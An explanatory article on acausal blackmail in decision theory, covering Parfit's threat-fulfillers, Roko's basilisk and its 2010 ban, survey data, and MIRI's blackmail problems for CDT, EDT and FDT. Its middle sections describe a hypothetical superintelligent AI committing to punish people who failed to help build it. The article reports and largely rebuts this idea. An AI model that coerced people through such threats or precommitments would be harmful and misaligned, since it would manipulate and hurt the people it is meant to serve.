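# Acausal blackmail: threats between agents that only predict each other

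## What acausal blackmail is, and Parfit's account of threats (1984)

Acausal blackmail, or acausal extortion, is a threat that influences its target only because the target predicts the threatener. The threatener sends no message or other causal signal, and may live far away or in a later century. The target works out how the threatener would respond to each choice the target could make, and decides whether to give in from that reasoning alone. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, and its cases are thought experiments. The best known is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument about a hypothetical future AI. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) had already worked out much of the underlying logic in *Reasons and Persons*, for people who can read one another's intentions but still make their threats out loud.

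### Threats, warnings and offers

Parfit starts from the sentence "I shall do X unless you do Y". He calls it a warning if doing X would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and a threat if doing X would be worse for both. A landlord who will let the flat to somebody else unless the tenant signs by Friday is giving a warning. A landlord who will burn the building down unless the tenant signs is making a threat. Threats are puzzling because, once the listener has refused, the speaker would do better not to carry them out.

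In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier uses nearly the same definition. In his example, two farmers share a lane. One plans to stop helping with repairs, expecting the other to maintain it alone. The other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair, which would hurt them both.

Parfit's test doesn't separate threats from offers. Kiener's *Coercion* defines an offer as a proposal to make someone better off if they comply, and a threat as a proposal to make them worse off if they don't. Telling them apart therefore requires a comparison with how things would otherwise have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion gives the example of "your money or your life", which is robbery in a back alley but possibly a life-saving offer from a drug company.

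One way to tell a threat from an offer is to ask whether it would leave the recipient worse off than the default, but the default is hard to define. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate on coercion, described a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which correctly makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to settle every case, but then a power company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills would wrongly count as coercing them, because customers would prefer free electricity.

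The problem is harder when the two sides disagree about the default. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* brings up a firefighters' strike, in which city hall and the union each accuse the other of endangering people. If city hall's default is crews working for current pay, and the union's is crews working for fair pay, each side can sincerely feel blackmailed.

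The post raises a more basic problem. Once someone has made the demand, the default will no longer happen, so the target is left with two options, and their payoffs don't show whether the situation is blackmail or trade. For example, leaving your car undamaged could be described as a charitable gift. Another commenter proposes defining the default as what the other party would do if they didn't think you respond to incentives. This seems to be on the right track, since it identifies harm done only to influence you. But the same commenter noticed that an agent could gain by first making itself sadistic, so that it would hurt you anyway and its threats would look like offers to stop. Any rule of the form "never give in to threats" has the same problem.

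### When a threat pays

Suppose the two sides do agree on the default. A threatener demands an amount D, has no way of backing out, and loses c if the target refuses and the punishment has to go ahead. The target pays with probability q. The threatener's expected result is qD − (1 − q)c, and staying silent brings zero, so the threat is worth making only if

qD > (1 − q)c, or equivalently q > c/(c + D).

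If D = 10 and c = 40, the threshold is 40/50, or 0.8. If the target pays with probability 0.9, the threatener expects 9 − 4 = +5. At 0.7, the threatener expects 7 − 12 = −5, so a sensible threatener does not make the threat. Gauthier, who reasons the same way in words, points out that a threat can be worth making even when the threatener expects it to fail. If D = 40 and c = 10, for example, a one-in-five chance of payment is enough to break even.

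The harm to the target affects the formula only through q, because a frightened target is more likely to pay. So if the target lowers q below the threshold and the threatener knows this, the threatener no longer has a reason to make the threat.

The assumption that the threatener can't back out is doing a lot of work here. After a refusal, D is gone, and carrying out the threat just costs c. Gauthier argues that a rational agent normally cannot go through with it: she would end up worse off than if she dropped the matter now, and also worse off than if she had never spoken. Knowing this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat either. (Promises are different. A farmer who gets help with the harvest and then returns the favour has still gained from the exchange.)

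Gauthier allows an exception for a threat that belongs to a policy, meaning a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does for each thing it might observe. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money on one occasion and still earn more overall than a firm with no such policy. Even with a policy, a rational agent cannot sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, one where the agent would lose more if the threat failed than it could ever gain from the whole policy.

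### Taking away the message

An entry on LessWrong gives the standard example of a threat with no message. Alice lives before Bob exists, but she knows his source code, the program that determines everything he does. It makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Bob cannot contact her, since she makes her choice before he exists. Yet if she is certain he will exist, reading his code seems to give her the same reason to pay that a spoken threat would.

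For this to work, Alice must predict Bob accurately. Bob's conduct must also depend on hers, because if he would punish her whatever she did, she would gain nothing by paying. And Bob must follow through even though doing so no longer helps him, because Alice will have paid or refused long before.

Whether Bob gains from being a punisher depends on how accurately Alice predicts him. A threatener who relies on spoken threats collects nothing if he stays silent, but when no message is needed, Alice might misjudge Bob and pay him even if he would never have punished anyone. Let q₁ be the chance that she pays if Bob is a punisher, and q₀ the chance that she pays if he isn't. Being a punisher raises Bob's expected payment by (q₁ − q₀)D, but he also expects to lose (1 − q₁)c from punishing. With D = 10, c = 40 and q₁ = 0.9, his net gain is 9 − 4 = 5 when q₀ is zero. If Alice would have paid a harmless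 Bob half the time anyway, it is 4 − 4 = 0. If her guesses are unrelated to whether Bob is a punisher, being one brings him no extra payment and he still expects to lose (1 − q₁)c.

Whether Bob would follow through depends on how he makes decisions, and decision theorists disagree about how to make them. Their classic test is Newcomb's problem. A chooser faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed one, and may take the closed box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the chooser would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted both. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the chooser picks the act with the best expected causal effects. That means taking both boxes, because the contents are already settled and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed one alone. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the chooser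 picks the act that would be the best news about how things stand. That means taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside.

The same split appears in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. In the LessWrong entry's version, two players who cooperate get $10 each and two who defect get $1 each, while a lone defector gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. CDT treats the copy's move as independent of the player's own. If the copy cooperates with probability p, CDT values cooperating at 10p and defecting at 15p + (1 − p), which is 4p + 1 higher and therefore better for every p. So both copies defect and get $1 each, even though identical players make the same move and would have got $10 each by cooperating.

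Bob sits in the chooser's seat of a Newcomb problem, with Alice as the predictor. If he runs CDT, he will see that punishing her cannot cause her to have paid, and he won't waste resources on it. Alice reads this in his code and keeps her money. EDT doesn't rescue the threat once Bob has seen whether she paid, because punishing her can't be news about a fact he already has. (In Newcomb's problem the chooser can't see into the closed box, which is what gives EDT its grip.)

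Under the logical decision theories (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory), an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or somebody predicts it. If Bob reasons this way, he treats his decision about punishing Alice as also settling what she predicts, insofar as she models him accurately. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before any observation, then follows it whatever it observes. If q₁ is high enough, the best policy can be to punish Alice if she doesn't pay, and an updateless Bob will then do so even after finding that she didn't.

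So such a Bob can perhaps threaten Alice, but she may be a logical decision theorist too, and Bob has to predict her when he picks his policy. If she would refuse regardless, q₁ is zero, and Bob loses c and gains nothing from the policy. According to the LessWrong entry, an agent's ability to follow through on acausal threats doesn't imply that others can blackmail it, and a working threat would need a great deal of shared information and trust between the two.

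### Parfit's threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit approached the follow-through problem through dispositions. He imagined people who are transparent, meaning they cannot deceive one another. Their transparency serves the same purpose as the source code does for Alice. They are also never self-denying, so they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. If one of them tried to make a threat, everyone could see that he would back down.

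Suppose one of them becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats but makes them only when he expects to gain, and everyone believes him. He might use threats only to defend himself, but he could also demand the largest share of anything that needs his cooperation, or threaten mutual destruction unless the others become his slaves. Parfit argues that the others should respond by becoming threat-ignorers, who never give in to a threat, even when they can see that giving in would leave them better off. A threat-fulfiller who can see this disposition has no reason to threaten them, because the threat would fail and he would then carry it out at his own cost.

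In an appendix to the book, Parfit works out who gains from these changes. A threat-fulfiller gains most when nobody else ignores threats, and nothing when everybody else does. A threat-ignorer gains most in a world full of threat-fulfillers, but he only avoids a loss and can't end up better off than he started. Parfit concludes that each person would probably do better to acquire both dispositions, whatever the others did, but that everyone might end up worse off if they all did so, as in a prisoner's dilemma. He also remarks that ignoring threats can itself be a way of fulfilling one, if the person has threatened to ignore the threats of others.

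Parfit then tests the threat-ignorer with a two-part story. In "My Slavery", two transparent and never self-denying people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow the island up. By regularly threatening to explode it, he forces the other to work for him. The only limit on his power is that he must leave the slave's life worth living, since otherwise the slave would lose nothing by refusing. The slave cannot escape by killing him, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can end his slavery by making himself transparently a threat-ignorer. This works only because the bomb's owner has "foolishly" not threatened in advance to ignore any such change. Parfit judges the remaining risk of a new threat small compared with the near-certain benefit, so the change is rational even by the standard of pure self-interest.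 He supposes that, to make the change, the slave must also bring himself to believe that ignoring threats is always rational.

In the sequel, "How I End My Slavery", the owner forgets for a moment that the other man has changed, and repeats his standard threat to get a coconut. The former slave knows that refusing means death. He acts on his new belief and refuses, and the owner blows them both up.

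Parfit argues that the refusal was irrational, because it was disastrous for the man who refused and better for no one. It was rational for him to acquire the disposition and the belief that went with it, but that does not make the act rational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". In a companion case, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that no threat can sway him. Taking the drug is sensible, but what he does under its influence is still crazy.

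Gauthier resisted this separation of disposition from act. Parfit (2001) recounts in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier at first accepted that the man with the coconut acts rationally, because he had good reason to acquire his disposition. Gauthier later retreated to a weaker rule, that acting on a disposition is rational only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit answers by supposing that being a threat-ignorer had saved the man's life some time ago. The weaker rule then again implies that he should die for a coconut. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed, so he would soon be free if he gave way. It is hard to see why the past benefit should make it rational for him to ignore the threat now.

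That seems right as an answer to Gauthier, but it has less force against a logical decision theorist, who doesn't appeal to past benefits. On that view, the refusal and the owner's expectation of a refusal both come from the same decision procedure, so a man who would hand over the coconut at the last moment was worth threatening all along. Parfit's story depends on the owner's lapse of memory, which produces a threat that the disposition to refuse should have prevented. The logical decision theorist can reply that one should judge a policy across every case in which somebody might predict it, and that cases like this one are rare, but Parfit's man knows he is in one of them.

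## Roko's basilisk and Yudkowsky's response, from 2010

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on the community blog LessWrong about an AI that nobody had built yet threatening people who lived before it. Unlike Parfit's bomb owner, the AI could not see the people it was threatening. Readers later named the argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because Roko suggested that thinking it through made a person more likely to be targeted. The argument fails for several independent reasons, and most commenters on LessWrong rejected it at the time.

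### Roko's argument

Roko was writing for people who gave money to reduce existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or wreck its future for good. Some of them supported the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Roko was an intern there, and LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked there on how to make a very powerful AI safe. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an account on a wiki critical of LessWrong, Roko wrote on 22 July about donors torn between the cause and their loved ones, and posted the basilisk the next day. It rests on four premises:

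1. People succeed in building an AI far more powerful than themselves, and it acts on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for what human values would amount to if somebody worked them out fully and consistently.
2. The AI uses a decision theory, such as Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, that lets it honour a threat even when doing so can no longer cause anything useful.
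3. The AI would rather have existed sooner, because more than 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved many of them. So it has a motive to make people in its past give more.
4. Some of those people can foresee all this. The AI can influence them by being the kind of agent that punishes anyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than their whole disposable income.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), by LessWrong user Rob Bensinger, explains that Roko took this as a reason not to build such an AI. A commenter called Gerard had objected that threats of torture would bring the institute no extra money, only a mob with pitchforks at its gates. Roko agreed, writing that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks" and wanted to replace CEV with something that couldn't use such incentives.

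In the post, Roko also suggested a way out for nervous donors, which may have confused later readers. They could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving away any winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the donor would win and give the money away. When a commenter asked Roko if he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

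### Would the AI carry out the threat?

An AI that acted on humanity's considered values would presumably share the common human objection to torture. In a Reddit comment that RationalWiki quotes without a date, Yudkowsky said there was about zero chance that a "Friendly" AI would torture people who hadn't helped create it. He added that if he ever expected a design to behave that way, he would build a different one. Roko had admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian". That description might fit an AI that only counted lives saved, but such an AI wouldn't be following human values as most people understand them.

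Even if the AI is willing to punish people, it has the same problem as Bob, because punishing them afterwards uses resources and can't change what they did. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle in a Reddit comment from August 2014, which the LessWrong moderator Raemon reprints in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023). Yudkowsky didn't treat it as decisive, because it relies on causal decision theory, and an AI with a logical decision theory might still carry out the punishment.

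Yudkowsky's next objection applies even to an AI with a theory like that. The AI does best if people give money because they believe it will punish them otherwise, and it then punishes no one. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is like persuading the other player that you will cooperate and then defecting. A target has a reason to give only if she can rule out this kind of deception, which would require knowing a great deal about how the AI reasons.

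The formula for Bob's net gain from being a punisher, (q₁ − q₀)D − (1 − q₁)c, also applies to the AI. D is now what the AI gains when somebody gives, and q₁ and q₀ are the chances that the person gives if the AI is a punisher and if it isn't.

Roko thought D was enormous. RationalWiki quotes him arguing that, with 10⁵⁰ lives at stake, the gain could outweigh a probability of one in a billion. If D is that large, what the AI loses by punishing hardly matters. But the first term is zero for any D if q₁ equals q₀, as it does for somebody who gives because a blog post scared them. They would have given whether or not the AI turned out to be a punisher, so the AI gains nothing by being one.

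Even if a minute difference between q₁ and q₀ is enough when D is so large, the difference would also need the right sign, and a policy of torture could easily make people less willing to help. It had that effect on Roko, who followed the reasoning to the end and ended up wanting a different AI.

Another question is which AI to fear. Yudkowsky remarked in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI, and Roko said in 2020 that the basilisk has the same weakness as Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and the standard reply is that some other god might punish that belief. Roko's AI would punish people for not trying to save the world, but the blogger Ziz LaSota wrote that she had come to expect torture by unfriendly AIs if she kept trying.

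A user in a 2014 LessWrong thread, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, answered that the possibilities don't cancel out exactly, because humans will build any future AI, so we know something about it. That's fair, but we'd need to know much more to predict whom the AI would punish, and for what.

### Could a person today be a target?

In his August 2014 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get blackmailed this way even if they tried. A person would need something like the AI's source code to be in Alice's position. Raemon makes the same point about computing power, arguing that modelling an AI closely enough to strike a specific, conditional deal with it might take a brain the size of a planet, and that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count.

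The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes, thinks agents wouldn't need full simulations of each other to make acausal deals. They could use short proofs about what the other would agree to, which take far less computation. If he is right, the size of a human brain is less of an obstacle than Raemon suggests. But a person's proof would still need true premises about this particular AI, and nobody has them. One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried that this defence would no longer apply after AI arrives. That worry doesn't give anyone a reason to obey an imagined AI today.

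If the AI arrived after its targets had died, it could only punish copies of them. Roko's argument would then also require that people have reason to fear harm to their copies, and that the AI could reconstruct those copies from information that has mostly disappeared. RationalWiki lists both among the basilisk's assumptions. Yudkowsky objected when the wiki attributed the first to timeless decision theory, which he said takes no position on it.

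Finally, a target can refuse, as Parfit's threat-ignorers do, and so remove the motive for the threat. An AI that can't predict the refusal doesn't model the person well enough to bargain with them. A user in the 2014 thread objected that the AI could commit to punishing even people who refuse. It would lose a little each time someone refused, but the commitment might frighten many others into giving in. The LessWrong post *Blackmail, continued* similarly warns that if other targets give in, threateners will keep making threats, and those who resist can suffer for it.

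Both objections have some force between agents that can observe one another's commitments or behaviour, but much less when the target is a person living before the AI, who can't see what it has committed itself to. For the same reason, the AI would have no way of making its threat depend on a particular reader, so even readers who suspect they would give in under pressure don't need to train themselves to be fearless.

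### The 2010 comment, the ban and the later explanations

Yudkowsky replied promptly and furiously, calling Roko an idiot. He told readers, in capitals, not to think in detail about superintelligences deciding whether to blackmail them, because only that could give the superintelligences a motive to follow through. He thought the right policy was obviously to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", though nobody could yet prove it. People could leave any trade worth making to a friendly AI, he said. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try imagining a blackmailer in detail would know enough to succeed, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

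Yudkowsky deleted the post and its entire discussion within four hours, according to RationalWiki. His notice gave a different reason, that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He thought this would justify removing it even if nothing in it were true. Roko had mentioned that somebody at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Roko deleted his other posts and left the site. In December 2010 he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and put the probability of the harm he feared at around 1 in 500.

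Yudkowsky also banned the topic for about five years, until October 2015. In December 2010, a user responded to the ban with an ordinary, causal threat to email right-wing bloggers every time the moderators censored a post. The emails were meant to help get some harmful regulation passed, and so make a catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky didn't give in.

Yudkowsky began to discuss the basilisk openly about two and a half years after the post, in a Reddit thread for uncensored discussion. In his fullest explanations, on Reddit in August 2014, he admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about an AI based on CEV, and that his mistake was failing to make this clear. He had feared some unknown variant that could survive the obvious objections. He thought no version of the idea could benefit anybody, so he saw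 no reason to expose readers to it, however unlikely it was to be true. Elsewhere he called removing the post "a huge mistake".

This account only partly fits what he wrote in 2010. He already doubted that anyone knew enough to be a target. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do terrible things, and denying them that motive was one of his stated reasons for the ban. So people who concluded that he took the danger seriously had some grounds. A user in the 2014 thread described his position more precisely, saying that he had rejected Roko's exact scenario but not the possibility that something like it could be dangerous.

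In the undated Reddit comment, Yudkowsky also wrote that his decision theories "say that rational agents ignore blackmail threats". In 2010 he had described ignoring such threats as common sense that still lacked a formal proof.

### Did the ban make sense?

An information hazard is information that can harm people merely because they know it. Yudkowsky's rule was to keep a possible hazard off the site if it had no upside, without first deciding whether the danger was real. This seems reasonable for an obscure idea that nobody would miss. Bensinger argues that Yudkowsky handled the case badly. A public scolding was the wrong way to contain Roko's argument if somebody might have repaired it and made it dangerous, and if nobody could, keeping up the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

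The ban also hurt the anxious readers it was supposed to protect, because the comments that moderators removed were generally full of counterarguments. Some of these readers emailed RationalWiki's editors for help, and the editors wrote their article in response.

A commenter on Bensinger's post partly defended censorship in general, arguing that nobody hears about it when it works, so we can't judge how often it fails from the famous failures. That's true, but censorship did fail in this case.

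### What the public heard, and how many believed it

While LessWrong kept quiet about the basilisk, other sites explained it. In July 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and described LessWrong users as freaked out by it. That November the webcomic xkcd joked about building an AI to torment everyone who failed to mock "the Roko's Basilisk people", a line preserved in explain xkcd's *1450*. LessWrong users expected curious visitors, and one user found that the top search result was RationalWiki's article, with nothing from Yudkowsky on the first page. Yudkowsky replied in the thread that the official policy was still to discuss the subject elsewhere.

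Bensinger tried to correct two errors in these accounts. The first was that LessWrong users accepted Roko's argument. Slate never established how many of them did, if any, and the main evidence that they did was the ban. The second was that the argument was a plea for donations. RationalWiki had introduced it as an argument "used" to get people to adopt certain ideas about AI or give money to them, but cited nobody who had used it that way. Business Insider concluded that you had better help the robots. Bensinger thinks people confused "if we build this AI, it will punish us" with "we will build this AI, so we had better help". Roko asserted the first and concluded that we shouldn't build it.

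The corrections had limited effect. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* still presents Roko as asking whether we should help the AI or risk eternal punishment. This reading invites comparison with religion. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler analyses the basilisk as a case of "implicit religion", in which people's commitments take a religious form outside any church.

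The best numbers come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, whose respondents were self-selected. Of the 1,469 people who answered whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 (5.1%) said yes, 339 (23.1%) said yes but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 1,055 (71.8%) said no. Even the 5% may be too high, because eight of the 75 had said earlier that they didn't know what the basilisk was, and a few percent of people will say yes to almost anything in a survey. Only about half of the 75 thought such thought experiments were dangerous for reasons of decision theory.

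More respondents worried about the basilisk than believed in it. RationalWiki also reports that 8.8% had felt some anxiety about it, and a further 11.8% had done so "only because I worry about everything". The worry was usually brief. Of the 804 people who said how long their longest spell lasted, 711 chose an hour or less, and 13 chose a month or more. So Bensinger was right that the community didn't accept the argument, but a small number of people did worry about it for a long time.

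### Readers who are still frightened

In 2023 Raemon wrote that about once a month a new user came to LessWrong worried about the basilisk or some other form of acausal extortion. Other users would explain why it doesn't work, and the new user would reply with an edge case the explanation hadn't covered. Raemon had the impression that many of these people were caught in an anxiety loop that further analysis kept going. The subject was still coming up in April 2026, when somebody posted *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* on LessWrong and readers voted it down to −8 points.

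Raemon's practical argument for not thinking about acausal extortion doesn't depend on settling the decision theory. It's sensible to stop if thinking about it is dangerous, and also if it isn't, because then worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. Since it's hard to stop on command, Raemon suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends and something else interesting to think about. Someone who wants to talk it through could ask a friend to take the question seriously for one or two conversations, to understand it well enough to move on.

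For intrusive worry that persists, Raemon recommended seeing a therapist or asking a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression. Raemon guessed that one of these conditions contributes to more than 30% of cases lasting over a month. These suggestions were first guesses, since Raemon hadn't watched anybody go from very worried to not worried. RationalWiki, however, reports that people have worked through the fear and calmed down. Raemon knew roughly 100 people who took acausal trade seriously, weren't worried about extortion, and mostly got on with their daily lives.

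## The argument for never paying, 2014 to 2018

When Yudkowsky told LessWrong's readers in 2010 to ignore acausal blackmail, he admitted that nobody could yet prove this was the right policy. Two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later tried to make the case for it. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) used blackmail to test what an ideal decision procedure would have to do. The blackmailers in the paper do send a demand, but only after predicting that the target will pay. Here the threatener predicts the target, the reverse of the case of Alice and Bob, so the target's best protection is to be predictably unwilling to pay.

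### Choosing a policy before the threat

In Counterfactual Blackmail, an AI system has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code, which lets her predict its behaviour perfectly. She has written a virus that would crash the market, costing her and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the AI can stop it. The researcher is cautious, so she releases it only if she is confident that the AI will pay. She can't call the virus back, so once she has released it she can't back out of her threat.

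Once the researcher has released the virus, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. She releases it because she predicts that the agent will pay. She would not release it against an agent she expected to refuse, so that agent would lose nothing.

Before the researcher obtained its code, the CDT agent would have paid for a way to bind itself to refuse, since that would have caused her to predict a refusal. But it decides again after the virus appears, and then it pays. Soares and Fallenstein propose policy selection, in which an updateless agent compares whole policies instead of single acts. "Pay if the virus appears" leads to a loss of $100 million and "refuse if the virus appears" leads to no loss, so the agent refuses even if the virus appears.

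The agent can seem to be ignoring evidence. Soares and Fallenstein explain that it acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing a real virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. They also argue that policy selection loses nothing, because "do whatever looks best after each observation" is one of the policies the agent can pick.

### Why a CDT agent won't fix itself

Retro Blackmail shows that even a clever CDT agent sometimes wouldn't rewrite itself to remove this weakness. The researcher now has the agent's original source code, and the agent can change its code before she decides about the virus. She knows this, so she uses the original code to work out whether the agent would make the change.

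Suppose the change is a patch that makes the agent refuse all demands of this sort. The CDT agent regards the researcher's model of it as something separate, whose choice it cannot cause. It sees four possible results, in millions of dollars:

| | Model takes the patch | Model declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the patch | 0 | −150 |
| Agent declines the patch | 0 | −100 |

If the model takes the patch, the researcher expects a refusal and never releases the virus. If the model declines it, she expects payment and releases the virus, and a patched agent then loses $150 million instead of $100 million. Declining is never worse and may be better, so the CDT agent declines. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent certain its model would decline might even pay $49 million to avoid the patch, because having it would cost $50 million. The researcher foresees this and collects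 her $100 million.

Offering the patch before she obtains the code doesn't help if she will still obtain the original. CDT agents have reason to rewrite themselves to influence predictions that somebody will base on their new code, but they treat any prediction based on the old code as something they can't affect.

A logical decision theorist rules out two of the cells in the same table, because the agent and the model run the same code on the same question. Either both take the patch and the loss is zero, or both decline and the loss is $100 million, so the theorist takes the patch. The patch isn't necessary, though, because the same reasoning leads the theorist to refuse to pay without it.

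Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that reaches this answer by searching for proofs. It lists the outcomes from best to worst (0, −100 and −150) and looks for a proof that some policy leads to the best one. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, so it selects refusal. The procedure is meant to define the best policy, and nobody could run it in full because it needs an oracle that can always determine whether a proof exists.

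### How accurate the blackmailer must be

In the later paper, *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares calculate what an agent should do when predictors make mistakes, as real ones do. Functional decision theory (FDT) is their version of logical decision theory. A CDT agent weighs each outcome by P(outcome | do(act)), the outcome's probability when the act and its effects are changed. An FDT agent uses P(outcome | do(decision function outputs act)), where changing the function's output also changes every accurate prediction of it.

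In the Mechanical Blackmail problem, a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay. CDT and EDT agents both pay, because once the program is running, paying $1,000 avoids a loss of $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts this perfectly never starts the program.

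Now suppose there is a 0.0009 chance that she mistakes a refuser for a payer. The expected costs of the two policies are:

- paying: 1 × $1,000 = $1,000
- refusing: 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

Refusing is still cheaper on average. In general, if D is the demand, H is the damage to the target and ε is the chance that the blackmailer wrongly targets a refuser, the agent should refuse only if

εH < D, or equivalently ε < D/H.

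In this case D/H is 0.001. At an error rate of 0.002, refusing costs $2,000 on average, so the same agent pays. (The paper says it would pay at a rate of 0.011%, presumably a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs only $110.) The argument for "never paying" is therefore an argument for not paying accurate predictors, and how accurate they must be depends on the size of the demand relative to the threatened loss. In the virus cases, where the demand is $100 million and the threatened loss is $150 million, refusing is the better policy as long as the researcher wrongly targets fewer than two in three refusers.

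The rule assumes that the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay. If she finds only a fraction t of them, paying costs tD on average, and the condition for refusing becomes ε < tD/H. When t is one half, paying costs $500 on average, so an agent facing an error rate of 0.0009 should pay. If she targets payers and refusers equally often, t equals ε, and paying is better whenever the demand is smaller than the damage. Refusing protects an agent only to the extent that it makes the blackmailer less likely to target that agent, so blackmailers who commit to their threats regardless of the target's policy are a harder problem.

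### Money without a threat

A predictor can also extract money without threatening anyone. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. It sends the letter only if either the house is clean and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. The letter explains this rule and asks for the money.

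An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that the house must be clean if she pays and must have termites if she refuses. A clean house is much better news, so she pays the $1,000, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, treats this case as decisive against EDT. The correlation between paying and a clean house is real, but the paper argues that it is spurious as a reason to act.

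In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an investor faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost $150 million, and the predictor's letter asks for $100 million. An investor who refuses to pay expects to lose 0.004 × 150, or $0.6 million. An investor who pays faces the same risk of scandal, but also receives the letter in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and so expects to lose 0.6 + 0.996 × 100, or $100.2 million. The predictor doesn't make the scandal more likely or threaten to.

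### Schwarz's objection

An agent that refuses to pay can do well on average and still be unlucky in a particular case. If an FDT agent receives the letter in Mechanical Blackmail, it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost $1,000,000, but it refuses anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because being the kind of agent that refuses is advantageous.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls such recommendations insane. He had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In his example, you have a secret that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people very reliably, but not infallibly. You are certain you will never be in a similar position again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. "Of course you should pay!"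 he writes. An FDT agent refuses because refusers are rarely blackmailed, but this agent is already being blackmailed, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Parfit made the same objection to dying for a coconut.

The error-rate rule makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, D/H is one in a million. A blackmailer who wrongly targets one refuser in 100,000 would be extremely accurate by human standards, but refusing would still cost $10 on average, so an FDT agent would pay the dollar. A commenter called James made this point on Schwarz's blog in 2022. Schwarz correctly replied that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for the FDT agent to refuse. At one error in ten million, refusing costs ten cents on average, so the agent refuses to pay the dollar even if it is the rare refuser who gets the letter and will be ruined.

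In a January 2019 discussion on LessWrong, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one defender of FDT argued that Schwarz's example is logically inconsistent, because a blackmailer would never have targeted an FDT agent. This argument holds if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, but others in the thread pointed out that Schwarz's blackmailer can be wrong.

In a more interesting reply there, a user questioned who is facing the choice. To predict you, the blackmailer has to work out what you would do with the letter in front of you, so the "you" making the choice may exist only in the prediction. If that version refuses, the real you never receives a letter. Another user objected that a blackmailer can predict people without simulating them, for instance from nervous body language. If a CDT agent might be a conscious simulation and cared about the original, it could also have reason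 to refuse, since its choice would then cause the blackmailer's prediction.

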